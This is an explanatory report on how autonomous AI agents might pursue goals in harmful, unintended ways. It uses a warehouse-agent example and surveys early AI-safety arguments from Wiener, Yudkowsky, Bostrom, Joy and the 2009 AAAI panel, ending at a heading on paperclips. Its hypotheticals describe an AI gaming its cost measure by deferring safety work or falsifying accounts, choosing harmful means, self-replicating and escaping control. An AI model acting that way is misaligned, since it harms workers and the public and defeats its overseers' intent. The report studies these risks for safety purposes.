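# How autonomous AI systems could pursue goals in unintended ways that harm people

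## What does it mean for a machine to pursue a goal in an unanticipated way?

An autonomous AI system may pursue a result its builders never wanted, or pursue the right result by means they would have forbidden. If the system is capable and has few limits on what it can do, it can harm people without anyone intending it. Researchers in AI safety, the field that tries to prevent AI systems from causing harm, have debated this risk at length since the early 2000s. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, 2023), a history of the field, focuses mostly on two writers in its account of that decade. Eliezer Yudkowsky used the term Friendly AI for AI that makes real-world plans and whose actions benefit people and do not harm them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote about superintelligence, an intellect far better than the best human minds in practically every field.

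Much of this early work assumed a sudden takeoff, in which AI goes from roughly human-level to far greater ability in days or months. A gradual takeoff would take years or decades. People still disagree about whether the danger depends on a sudden takeoff, but the basic ideas make sense either way.

### A warehouse and its software agent

Suppose a company puts software in charge of a warehouse and tells it to keep running costs low. The software reads stock levels and prices, orders goods, books lorries, sets the heating and pays the bills. It is an agent, a system that chooses actions to bring about some result. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) defines an AI agent more narrowly, as a system that makes plans, adapts over many uncertain steps and acts on its surroundings "with little to no human oversight".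 That last condition comes in degrees, and autonomy is the degree to which a system acts for long stretches without a person approving each step. The warehouse agent has little autonomy if a manager approves every order, and a great deal if the manager reads a summary once a month.

A goal is the result that a system's choices tend to bring about across varied circumstances. For example, an agent might switch to electric heating when gas becomes expensive, and book a different trucking company when one raises its rates. These actions have little in common except that both keep costs down, which is why we call low costs the agent's goal.

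Theorists often write a goal as a utility function, a rule that gives every outcome a number, and the agent prefers the outcome with the higher number. If the number is minus the month's spending in pounds, a month that costs £39,000 scores −39,000, and the agent prefers it to one that costs £40,000. When the outcome is uncertain, the standard model weights each score by its probability. A plan with a 90% chance of costing £38,000 and a 10% chance of costing £60,000 has an expected cost of £40,200, so the agent would choose a certain £40,000 instead. Because the function counts only spending, a month in which a worker gets hurt scores the same as an equally expensive month without injuries. As Burden points out, human beings do not obviously choose by maximising any such function, and it is unclear whether very capable AI systems would. The function is a convenient model that may fit a real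 agent badly.

Spending is also a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the designers want. The company wants a well-run business, which is hard to measure, so it measures bills. In *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio describes the gap between a proxy and the real goal as one between the letter and the spirit of the law. He gives companies as an example. Society wants useful goods from them and uses profit as the proxy. This works reasonably well until a firm finds that polluting and paying the fine costs less than not polluting.

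The agent's supergoal, which it seeks for its own sake, is low costs. A cheaper electricity contract is a subgoal, which the agent seeks only because it lowers costs. Some subgoals, such as staying switched on, serve so many different supergoals that researchers call them convergent. Misalignment is a mismatch between what a system pursues and what its designers or users want. The mismatch may be harmless or go unnoticed for years.

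### Goals without feelings

Words like "seek" and "prefer" suggest an inner life, but the argument doesn't depend on machines having one. In *Intentional Systems*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1971) asked how a person might predict a chess computer's moves. In principle, one could follow its program line by line or trace the physical state of its circuits, but by 1971 the best chess programs were already too complex for even their designers to predict by reading the code. An opponent does better to assume that the machine is trying to win and work out which move would best achieve that.

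The prediction is the same whether or not the computer "really" has desires. Dennett held that treating it as if it does is a practical decision, independent of any view about its consciousness. Similarly, a warehouse manager who expects the agent to drop an expensive haulier can be right even if the agent isn't conscious. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of arguments for catastrophic risk, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini note that one of the main arguments requires only that AI systems be very good at the tasks that bring power, not that they become conscious or have humanlike beliefs and desires.

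### Three ways of going wrong

The company may state the goal badly, for example by scoring the agent on how low it keeps the total of the invoices paid each month. The agent then delays the fire-alarm service, lets the roof leak and pushes large payments into the following month. Its score improves, as the company asked, while the warehouse decays. Burden describes a more serious case, in which a very capable system, trained to maximise a company's profit, finds that elaborate fraud or altered accounts raise the profit figure more easily than honest trade. Researchers call this a failure of outer alignment. They use the term reward hacking when a system scores well on the measure without doing the intended task.

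Even if the company repairs the measure so that it counts leaks, injuries and late payments at their true cost, training can still produce a different goal. Engineers usually train a modern agent rather than write its behaviour by hand. They run it on many practice cases, score the results and adjust it so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. If prices were stable in every practice year, less stock would always mean lower costs, and an agent that had learned to keep the shelves empty would score as well as one that had learned to keep costs low. The company could not tell them apart by their scores. If shortages then pushed prices up every week, an agent trying to keep costs low would buy early, while one trying to keep the shelves empty would go on skilfully running down the stock. This is called goal misgeneralisation, in which a trained system keeps its skill in new circumstances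 but uses it to pursue a goal other than the intended one. Bales and colleagues explain that this can happen because no training process covers every situation the system will meet. Rewriting the instruction does not help here, because it was already correct.

In the remaining case, the goal and the training are both acceptable, but the agent does harm by pursuing the goal through a subgoal that no human set. For example, the agent pursues low costs, as the manager wants, but finds a haulier that is cheap because its drivers skip their rest breaks. In Bengio's military example, people tell an AI to destroy an enemy's computer networks, and it comes to treat the enemy's people as obstacles to that task.

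Harmful means should be distinguished from badly stated goals, even though a complete statement of the company's wishes would have ruled out exhausted drivers. Nobody gives machines or employees instructions that complete, and the cases call for different repairs. A bad measure needs rewriting, and a misdirected agent needs more varied training. Harmful means can often be stopped by limiting what the agent may do, for instance by requiring a person to approve every new haulier.

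### Malfunction and misuse

A malfunction is different from the pursuit of a wrong goal. Suppose a failing disk corrupts the order file and four hundred pallets of cat litter arrive. Costs go up, but the error serves no goal, and a new disk fixes the problem. If the supplier had refused the order, the broken machine would not have looked for another supplier, as an agent with a wrong goal would have. This is also why considering a machine's goals doesn't help predict breakdowns, which according to Dennett can be predicted only from the physical state of the particular machine. Casper and colleagues draw a similar distinction with two questions borrowed from engineering: "did I build the system right?" and "did I build the right system?" The ordering system with the failing disk fails the first test, while an agent that lets the roof leak to reduce this month's invoices passes the first and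 fails the second.

In deliberate misuse, an AI system may do exactly what its user asks. For example, a manager might tell the system to forge safety certificates, and it does. Preventing this requires stopping the manager or adding safeguards that make the system refuse.

Writers disagree on how these cases relate to "loss of control". *The Shadow Self* (2026), a study of agents built on language models, counts misuse, malfunction and misalignment as three kinds of loss of control, distinguished by what triggers them. It applies the term to any action outside the set that human ethics allows, so one forged certificate would qualify. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reserves the term for systems that operate outside anyone's control when regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. The narrower meaning is more useful because the wider one covers both a single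 bad order and a permanent loss of human authority. Misalignment makes loss of control in the narrower sense more likely but does not amount to it.

### Why autonomy matters

Suppose the warehouse agent takes 400 actions a day, and one in a thousand is harmful in a way that a manager would spot. A manager who approves every action would stop nearly all of the harm, but one who checks once a week would find 2,800 completed actions, about three of them harmful. This estimate optimistically assumes that the mistakes are independent. Actions that follow from a wrong goal all err in the same direction, and each can prepare the next. For example, the agent might give the cheap haulier one route and then a two-year contract, and by then the careful haulier has sold its lorries.

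More autonomous systems also tend to have more kinds of action available to them. Software that only recommends a supplier can do no worse than give bad advice. If it also has a bank account, an email address and permission to instruct other agents, the easiest way to meet its target may involve any of them. Having more actions available makes more useful plans possible, but also more plans that meet the target while defeating its purpose.

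Today's agents already do substantial work without supervision. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, reports their "time horizon", which its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which an agent should succeed with a given reliability, such as half the time. It does not measure how long the agent runs alone. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's latest results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The models' judgment lags behind. AI models designed tests for METR's staff, who found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's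 Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Hong tried six models on the everyday work of the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee. This gap is awkward for the warehouse, because anyone can check whether costs fell, but deciding whether a saving was acceptable takes judgment.

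### Do trained networks have goals at all?

Programmers gave the old chess computers an explicit goal. Nobody does this for a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on up to billions of numbers adjusted during training. The word "goal" may therefore be misleading, because it suggests one fixed target that is stored somewhere in the system and pursued in every situation. According to Bales and colleagues, Joe Carlsmith argues that systems with goals are so useful for complex tasks that designers will build them, or training will produce them even if nobody intends it. Eric Drexler replies that advanced AI without goals in the relevant sense is both possible and desirable.

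Part of the difficulty is deciding what counts as pursuing a goal. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) examine a definition close to Dennett's idea, in which a system is directed at a goal to the extent that assuming it optimises for that goal predicts its choices well. A mouse that keeps moving towards the cheese in a maze meets this definition. But if there is no cheese, all routes are equally good, so aimless wandering fits the hypothesis that the mouse is seeking cheese as well as any other behaviour would. It is also unclear whether the mouse's goal is this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to hunger. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because a measurement only shows how well some formal model fits the system.

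That conclusion weakens the case for risk less than it may seem to. Dennett had already treated goals as relative to someone's attempt at prediction, and a manager who can reliably predict harmful actions has reason to worry whichever philosophical account of goals is right. It is harder to determine which goal a system has, because "keep costs low" and "keep the shelves empty" predict the same behaviour in every ordinary year.

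Changing a system's circumstances can help narrow down which goal it is pursuing. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, move through small mazes to a target square. Rotating or mirroring the maze, or swapping start and target, made no significant difference to its performance, as one would expect if the target guided its moves. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the target in all 100 runs, so it could handle a subgoal. The researchers then removed the door but left the key. The model still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards it. Perhaps the model was pursuing a subgoal that no longer helped it reach the target, or perhaps it was only responding to the prompt, which explained what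 keys were for.

The team also decoded a rough map of the maze, including the target's approximate position, from the network's internal activity. The model's moves broadly agreed with this map. Such evidence helps because behaviour alone is ambiguous. An agent may fail because it lacks skill, or behave well only because good behaviour currently serves some other goal. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, also consider both internal representations and dispositions to act, and argue that language models meet key conditions of several philosophical theories of representation. However, representing a target is not enough to count as pursuing it.

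It would be evidence that the warehouse agent has a goal if it found a new saving when someone blocked the old one, accepted an expense now for a larger saving later, and dropped a subgoal once it no longer produced savings. It would be evidence against a goal if small changes in wording altered the result, if the agent missed obvious savings, or if repeated runs of the same task produced widely different behaviour.

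In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) measured how consistent AI models' errors are. They gave models the same question at least 30 times and split the errors using a standard formula, error = bias² + variance. Bias is the consistent part, as when an agent picks the same bad haulier every time, and variance is the inconsistent part. Variance's share of the total error runs from 0, where every mistake is consistent, to 1, where none is. In Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models, all since surpassed by newer models, this share rose the longer the models reasoned or acted. Harder questions do not fully explain the rise, because it also appeared when the researchers compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent than smaller ones on easy questions but more erratic on the hardest, though the second result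 was less clear. The researchers expect future AI failures to look more like industrial accidents than like steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

This is evidence against the idea that current networks consistently pursue a single goal, but it covers only some of the ways they can go wrong. A consistent error may come from a missing fact rather than a goal. More importantly, the tasks had clear right answers, and Hägele and colleagues saw no meaningful fault in how the targets were stated. They worry that when designers state a target badly, the resulting bias would come to dominate as models become more capable and make fewer errors of other kinds. A more capable warehouse agent would then make fewer random mistakes with the invoices but still leave the roof leaking.

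## Why did researchers of the early 2000s take the risk seriously?

In 2000 nobody could have built the warehouse agent. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, the most famous AI system of the time, had beaten the world champion three years earlier but could only play chess. Robots were in a worse state. The Cornell computer scientist Bart Selman recalled in a later talk, *Intelligence Explosion*, that robots could not really see or hear anything, and that researchers had developed planning and reasoning methods as if the machine would "somehow" get its perceptions. The programmer Bill Joy, then chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, wrote in *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000) that he had never felt he was designing an intelligent machine, because the ones he worked on were too fragile and too clearly unable to think.

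The people who warned about AI in those years therefore had no misbehaving agents to cite, and argued instead from their beliefs about minds, engineers and risk in general. Only some of their reasons depend on a sudden takeoff, so it helps to consider them separately.

### A small literature

Joy's article, published in *Wired* magazine in April 2000, discussed intelligent robots alongside genetic engineering and nanotechnology (building machines from individual molecules). A 1998 conversation with the inventor Ray Kurzweil had alarmed Joy, and he came to think that someone might build an intelligent robot by 2030.

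A year later, in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) set out a near-book-length design for a benevolent machine. He had founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000, and Burden notes that its mission at first was to build safe advanced AI, not just to study the dangers. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) catalogued threats that could end intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically limit what it could become. He ranked "badly programmed superintelligence" fourth among the sudden threats, behind the misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, and the shutdown of a computer simulation we might be living in. In a short 2003 paper, *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, he then asked what goals a superintelligence ought to have.

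Martin Rees, Britain's Astronomer Royal, wrote about catastrophe in general in *Our Final Century* (2003), as did the American judge Richard Posner in *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004). Neither book was mainly about AI. Rees even placed Kurzweil and the novelist Vernor Vinge, who both predicted a "singularity" of incomprehensibly fast progress, at or beyond what he called the "visionary fringe".

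Yudkowsky drafted *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* in 2006, and it appeared in 2008 as a chapter in an Oxford University Press volume that Bostrom co-edited. Yudkowsky reported that, as of January 2006, he knew of no major works on the subject to cite. In 2002 Bostrom had complained that scholars had written more about the life habits of the dung fly than about all existential risks combined.

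This scarcity is a reason to give the early arguments less weight. Bostrom cited Yudkowsky in 2003, and Yudkowsky thanked Bostrom for comments on his chapter, so their agreement counts for less than that of two researchers working independently. Few outsiders had yet tried hard to find flaws in the arguments.

### Norbert Wiener's warning of 1960

The central worry is much older than this group. Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) argued against the popular belief that only what people have put into a machine can come out of it.

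His evidence was a program that played checkers. In its simplest form, such a program scores each legal move by adding up factors such as pieces gained and freedom of movement, each with a fixed weight, and plays the move with the highest total. Between games, a learning version also reviews the record of past games, works out which weights would have corresponded best to winning, and uses those weights from then on. After 10 to 20 hours of this, the program could beat the person who had written it, using a strategy that nobody had programmed into it.

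Wiener then warned that machines may act so fast that people's criticism comes too late to be useful. He imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, which bankrupts its owner with unsold stock before the owner learns that production should have stopped six months earlier. His graver example was a machine that learns to direct a nuclear war. It must learn from war games, because nobody can train it on real nuclear wars. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country actually wants, the machine may win on points while the country is destroyed. He warned that anyone who uses a machine too fast to interrupt had better check beforehand that its purpose is the one "which we really desire".

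Wiener's argument does not require superintelligence. He thought the human brain would remain better than the machine at some level of reasoning "for a long time at least", and the factory in his example is not intelligent. This makes his argument easy to accept, but it also makes the danger easy to contain, since the factory's owner could have checked the bottles. The danger he described comes from the combination of speed and irreversibility, so it shrinks wherever people can slow the machine down or undo what it has done. Wiener recommended that human understanding of machines advance at the same pace as their performance.

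### Intelligence does not bring human motives with it

Bostrom argued in 2003 that a superintelligent machine need not have humanlike motives, though many people expect it to. He thought one could plausibly have serving humanity as its top goal and no wish to "liberate" itself, and that another could care only about making paperclips. He therefore rejected both the idea that a machine would become wiser and kinder as it became more intelligent and the idea that it would resent its masters and rebel.

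In his chapter, Yudkowsky argues from biology that an AI need not think like a human. If an adaptation needs ten genes, and half the population carries each gene independently of the others, the chance that any individual has all ten is (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. Selection can hardly favour an adaptation that so few individuals have in full, so complex adaptations evolve only where the genes they depend on are already common, and they end up nearly universal in the species. This is why people in every known culture feel joy, anger, fear and disgust and show them with the same facial expressions, and why we can predict one another by imagining ourselves in the other person's place. An AI does not share this ancestry, and Yudkowsky pictures humans as a tiny circle in one corner of a map of all possible minds.

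He also described a 1996 experiment by Barrett and Keil to show how stubborn the habit is. Their subjects said firmly that God can attend to many events at once. But when they retold stories about God rescuing drowning people, they described God finishing one task before starting the next. A separate group heard the same stories about a fictional supercomputer called Uncomp and made the same kind of mistake, though significantly less often. People may therefore keep picturing a machine as human even when they sincerely say it isn't like one.

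However, the experiment is about people, so it is not evidence of what an AI would want. The map of minds is also weaker evidence than it may seem, because engineers do not choose designs from it at random. The number of bad designs hardly matters if nobody would build them. Developers also now train language models on vast amounts of human writing, which gives the models many human habits of expression and reasoning. The distance between human and artificial minds may therefore be smaller than it looked in 2006, although a system can imitate how people talk about their motives without having those motives.

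The more modest claim that intelligence does not guarantee good motives still holds. Bostrom granted that a superintelligence might reason about ethics better than we do. It could still know what people approve of and have no desire to act on it, just as a good confidence trickster knows what the victim hopes for without caring whether the victim gets it.

The same reasoning also counts against the pessimists. In 2001 Yudkowsky headed one part of his book "Anthropomorphic Political Rebellion is Absurdity" and argued in another that selfishness is an evolved trait, which a designed mind need not have. In a later chapter he mocks the inference from what an AI could do to what it would do. A superintelligence could bake a cheesecake the size of a city, but nobody should expect it to without some reason. "A powerful AI could wipe out humanity, so we should not build one" and "a powerful AI could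 cure diseases, so we should" both omit any reason to think the AI would do so. Showing that an AI with alien motives would be dangerous requires a further argument about why so many different goals would lead it into conflict with people.

### Well-meaning and able people can cause disasters

Bostrom's 2003 paper describes two ways developers could fail to make a superintelligence benevolent. They may deliberately build it to serve only themselves, or "a well-meaning team of programmers" may "make a big mistake" in designing its goals. This report concerns the second. Yudkowsky remarked that very few people would press a button they knew would destroy the world, so he worried about people who felt certain that the button did something else.

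Such accidents have precedents. Bostrom described Australian researchers who tried to make a contraceptive virus to control mice and accidentally produced a modified mousepox that killed every unvaccinated animal and half of the vaccinated ones. Joy pointed out that antibiotics and the insecticide DDT saved lives but also led to resistant bacteria and mosquitoes.

Joy's main parallel was the atomic bomb. The physicists at Los Alamos began their work because they feared Hitler would get the bomb first, and they carried on after Germany surrendered. Before the first test, a calculation by Edward Teller had suggested that the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. A revised calculation put the chance of destroying the world at three in a million, and the physicists went ahead. Joy thought the project had gained a momentum that had little to do with its original purpose.

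These cases show that skill and good intentions do not prevent serious accidents, but not that an accident with AI could be as large as Bostrom feared. The mousepox stayed among mice, and doctors have so far coped with resistant bacteria. The atmosphere case is partly reassuring, because the physicists had a theory good enough to calculate the danger beforehand, and Teller later ruled it out completely. Yudkowsky conceded that nobody could do a comparable calculation for AI, and he took this as a reason to worry more. Not knowing the size of a danger is a reason not to feel reassured, but it is not evidence that the danger is large.

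### Builders may wrongly believe they understand what they have built

The chapter opens with Yudkowsky's claim that by far the greatest danger of AI is that "people conclude too early that they understand it". AI researchers had a reputation for promising a great deal and delivering little, and most observers inferred that AI is hard. Yudkowsky replied that making a star out of hydrogen is also hard, but astronomers have no such reputation because they never promised to make one. He attributed the AI researchers' reputation to how easily people form false beliefs about what a given design will do.

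He contrasted alchemists with civil engineers. An alchemist mixes reagents and expects gold, but cannot explain why that sequence should turn lead into gold rather than the reverse. An engineer who certifies a bridge for 30 tons cannot predict how any arbitrary heap of steel will behave. Similarly, under Rice's theorem, a well-known result in computer science, no general method can determine what every possible program computes. Engineers work within these limits by choosing designs they understand and adding a safety margin.

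Yudkowsky's example of alchemy in AI was the belief that an artificial neural network, trained by repeatedly correcting its errors, would turn out to be intelligent. His doubt that this would work now looks mistaken, because neural networks trained in essentially that way are the basis of today's most capable systems. Selman remarks that the field did not foresee their success and that many researchers had moved away from them.

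It has aged much better as a judgment about understanding. Yudkowsky described a path to catastrophe in which researchers accumulate algorithms that work, don't deeply understand how the whole system works, and still believe that it will be friendly. The first two parts describe modern practice fairly well, as the difficulties described in the previous section of finding out what goal a network has suggest. Developers differ in how far they believe that their systems will be friendly. Yudkowsky wrote that not knowing how to build a friendly AI is not deadly, provided you know that you don't know. A company that distrusts its system can test it and restrict what it may do, as the warehouse manager can by requiring approval for every new haulier.

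Joy reached a similar conclusion without relying on a theory of minds. He had spent his career trying to make software reliable, with what he considered limited success, and thought that people "tend to overestimate" their abilities as designers. Part of his evidence was the unreliability of software, which anyone who has used a computer can check.

### High stakes can justify attention at a low probability

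Bostrom estimated at least a 25% chance that an existential disaster would befall humanity. The estimate covered every risk on his list, including nanotechnology and asteroids as well as AI, and he labelled it a subjective opinion. He added that even a probability of about 1% would deserve very serious attention because so much is at stake. In 2003 he applied the same reasoning to superintelligence, which he thought was worth considering even for someone who saw only a small chance of it arriving soon.

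About six billion people were alive in the early 2000s, so a 1% chance that all of them would die amounted to 60 million expected deaths. A research programme that lowered the chance from 1% to 0.99% would save 600,000 lives in expectation, which few other programmes could match. Bostrom would also have counted the loss of all future generations, which makes the figure far larger.

The weak part of this calculation is the assumed reduction of 0.01 percentage points. Nobody could show in 2002 that research on AI safety would lower the probability at all, and if it would not, the size of the stakes makes no difference. Bostrom recognised this when he wrote that a risk is more serious if our actions can make its probability significantly greater or smaller. Another problem is that if a large enough disaster justifies attention at any probability, anyone can win the argument by inventing a larger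 one. This is not much of a problem at 1%, since people routinely insure their houses against less likely fires, but it would be at one in a trillion.

The basis for the 1% figure is harder to defend. Insurers have records of fires and astronomers can count asteroids, but Bostrom had no comparable data for superintelligence. He also warned of a "good-story bias", by which films and novels make dramatic disasters seem more likely than dull ones. A war against robots is the kind of disaster this bias makes seem more likely. Bostrom suggested correcting for the bias by giving more weight to disasters that would make poor films, such as humanity suddenly going extinct with no heroes and no fight. A disaster caused by machines pursuing a badly stated goal is arguably one of these.

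Still, the argument supports only paying some people to find out whether the danger is real. A sceptic who thinks the probability is 1% and a pessimist who thinks it is 50% can agree on that.

### Safety work has to start before the systems exist

Yudkowsky feared that if the wider field ignored the risks of powerful AI, "good tools and firm foundations" for making it safe would not be ready when someone became able to build it, because safety research takes years and is hard to speed up, while a breakthrough in capability may come without warning.

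Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, later gave the standard example of an expert dismissing a technology just before a breakthrough. On 11 September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford called the idea of getting power from atoms "moonshine", and the next day Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Russell added in *The Long-Term Future of (Artificial) Intelligence* that commercial and military momentum only grows, while shared standards take time to develop and global regulation takes even longer.

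Some examples point the other way. In 2000, Joy thought the breakthrough to "assemblers", molecular machines able to build almost anything, was quite likely within 20 years. They still do not exist, and detailed safety rules for them would so far have protected nobody. Rutherford's mistake shows that experts can be wrong about what is impossible, but we cannot infer from it which of their many other doubts are wrong.

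A more practical objection is that early safety researchers may study the wrong kind of AI system. In a comment on a 2008 essay by Yudkowsky, a reader argued that anyone who tries to make AI friendly without a concrete design will probably miss important things. The reader, apparently the AI researcher Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, also thought that solving the safety problem would take longer than building the first powerful system, so a team that took the time to solve it would probably not be the first to build one.

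In 2003 Bostrom argued that a superintelligence with a friendly top goal would stay friendly, because changing that goal would make it less likely to be achieved. He limited this claim to machines with a definite goal structure and a clearly identified top goal, and he recommended building machines that way. Developers instead built neural networks, in which nobody can point to where the top goal is written. Work on particular designs dated quickly, but the general questions about how to state goals and check behaviour lasted. That is a reason to start early on the general questions and to be cautious about detailed designs.

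### Software can be copied at almost no cost

Bostrom observed that once a developer has made one artificial mind, making another costs close to nothing apart from the hardware to run it. Each human warehouse manager takes years to train, but if the warehouse company's software works, the company can install the same agent in a thousand other warehouses over a weekend.

A thousand copies of an AI agent share the same faults, whereas a thousand human managers make different mistakes, many of which cancel out or stay local. The agents may all decide in the same week that fire-alarm servicing can wait, and their combined orders may create the shortage that each of them is trying to avoid. This is the most down-to-earth of the reasons from the 2000s, because it applies to ordinary software as much as to superintelligence.

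Joy found copying more alarming, and feared machines that could copy themselves without anybody's permission. A bomb explodes only once, he wrote, but "one bot can become many, and quickly get out of control". He acknowledged that runaway copying on computer networks had so far been at worst a nuisance that disabled machines or brought down a service, and his main fear was replication in the physical world. However, software needs computers to run on, and those computers have owners. Bostrom himself thought that one large intellect might be more efficient than many copies.

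Copying makes undetected mistakes worse, but it also makes a mistake easier to fix once someone finds it. Once the company has found the fault with the fire alarms, it can correct all thousand agents as quickly as it installed them, which no one has managed with human staff.

### The authors disagreed, and changed their minds

Bostrom worried about superintelligence, but in 2003 he still wanted it built "with great care, as soon as possible". He assumed that if superintelligence was feasible, someone would eventually build it, so humanity would have to face its risk in any case. He saw advanced nanotechnology as a separate risk, which a friendly superintelligence could help to prevent. If nanotechnology came first, humanity would have to survive both risks.

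Suppose, for illustration, that each technology carries a 10% risk of catastrophe. If nanotechnology comes first, the chance of surviving both is 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%. If superintelligence comes first and removes the other danger, the chance is 90%. But this assumes that building superintelligence faster does not make it riskier. If haste raises its risk to 20%, the chance of survival drops to 80%, slightly worse than waiting. Building superintelligence "with great care" conflicts with building it "as soon as possible", and Bostrom does not work out in his short paper how much of one he would give up for the other. Molecular assemblers have not arrived, so the main reason he gave for hurrying is now much weaker.

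Joy wanted society to hold back from the most dangerous research. His friend Danny Hillis, a computer designer whose judgment he respected more than anyone's, told him that the changes would come gradually and that people would get used to them. This did not reassure Joy, who had been reading a passage in which Theodore Kaczynski, the mathematician turned murderer known as the Unabomber, argued that people might drift into such dependence on machines that switching them off would amount to suicide. Joy loathed Kaczynski, who had gravely injured a friend of his, but saw some merit in the reasoning. In that passage, gradual change makes the danger possible because people never make a single decision to hand over control.

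Yudkowsky's views changed more than those of the other researchers. In 2001 he wrote confidently, and he marked both regulation and voluntary abstention from AI research with a minus sign. When sceptics described an AI that wrecks the solar system to solve a mathematical problem, he replied that everyone in the audience recognises this as unfriendly behaviour, so an AI that fully understood how people make such judgments might avoid it too. He cautioned readers against giving up hope too soon.

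*The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008) describes how Yudkowsky looked back in late 2002 at the AI he had proposed to build in 1997 and realised that it would have been lethal, if his plans were coherent enough to do anything. He had acknowledged the risk for some time without believing in it. He decided that he had to stop and admit he did not yet know how to build such a machine safely. Burden reports that Yudkowsky now regards most of his work from before 2002 as obsolete. In his 2006 chapter, Yudkowsky still refused to call friendly AI impossible, but he thought it more likely that the problem is solvable and "no one will get around to solving it in time".

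Yudkowsky deserves credit for abandoning a plan he had worked on for years, but the reversal also makes his later confidence harder to assess, as readers of the 2008 essay pointed out. One asked how much his past failures had lowered his confidence in his current views. Another complained that his method was "vague to the point of uselessness" and that nobody could ever test his position. This complaint was fair in 2008, when no AI system was capable enough to test his position on.

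### What mainstream AI researchers said

Researchers had already given the question some attention. The first edition of the standard textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* (1995), by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, ended by asking what would happen if the field succeeded. Their treatment was light: they mentioned futurists who thought humanity's survival might matter less once it had created a higher intelligence, and added only, "Something to think about, anyway." Russell recalls in *Defining Intelligence* that in 1994 the benefits and dangers seemed fairly balanced.

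The third edition, published at the end of 2009, treated the risk more seriously. MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute, reported in *Russell and Norvig on Friendly AI* (2013) that the book gave five other risks, such as unemployment, a paragraph or two each and the possible end of the human race three and a half pages. Russell and Norvig identified three ways in which an AI system might be more dangerous than ordinary software. First, it may misjudge the state of the world, as when a missile-defence system detects an attack that is not happening and retaliates. Second, its designers may give it the wrong utility function. If they tell it to minimise human suffering, for example, the best solution is to have no humans. Third, its learning may lead it to behave in ways nobody intended. Russell and Norvig considered this third danger the most serious and the only one unique to AI.

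Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig drew on Yudkowsky's chapter and on a paper in which Steve Omohundro suggested that even a chess program might become a threat. Yudkowsky proposed that designers build in friendliness from the start, but Russell and Norvig saw a risk both in fixing a machine's values and in letting them change. If people in 1800 had built a very powerful AI with the morals of the day, it would now be fighting to bring back slavery and take the vote away from women. Yet a machine allowed to revise its values may notice that people kill insects partly because insect brains are primitive, and conclude that it may kill people because human brains are primitive compared with its own. Their textbook, used in 1,200 universities, thus presented the problem to students as open, though this does not mean the field as a whole considered it urgent.

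The best evidence of what leading researchers thought comes from a panel that Eric Horvitz set up in 2008 as president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the main scientific society in the field. Horvitz and Selman chaired it, and AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants, including Andrew Ng, Tom Mitchell and Barbara Grosz. After months of discussion, they met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where molecular biologists had gathered in 1975 to consider the risks of recombining DNA. The biologists had met during a moratorium on their own experiments, but the AI researchers felt no such pressure and openly described progress in their field as somewhat disappointing.

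Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, in which computers design ever more intelligent computers, and about large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems. The group working on these questions suggested telling the public how unlikely such radical outcomes were and focusing on nearer-term problems. Other members discussed who would be liable when autonomous systems behaved in costly and unforeseen ways, and how criminals might use AI to improve computer viruses.

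In the same report, however, the panellists shared a sense that more research would be valuable on "understanding and verifying the range of behaviors of complex computational systems", to minimise unexpected outcomes. Some also wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion", so that technical work could help establish how likely one was. So 25 specialists who doubted the dramatic scenario still endorsed something close to what Wiener had asked for. Their doubts deserve weight because they knew the technology far better than Joy or Bostrom did. But the interim report does not explain how they arrived at "low likelihood", and their experience was with systems that could barely perceive their surroundings.

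In *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, Horvitz (2014) traces the study, a much longer project, back to the panel's work. Looking back after about five years, Selman said that the panel had found the warnings, which came from outside AI, too alarmist, but that a good fraction of AI researchers had since changed their view. He said the main cause was that machines were at last beginning to see and hear. Bostrom and Yudkowsky had made their arguments years before this progress made specialists listen.

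## How can a well-meant instruction lead to harm?

Two short stories from the early 2000s made the danger of a badly stated goal famous. In each, a machine follows its instruction literally and destroys humanity in the process. Both are crude as forecasts, but they go wrong at different points, and the difference matters for the objections critics later raised.

### Paperclips and the false utopia

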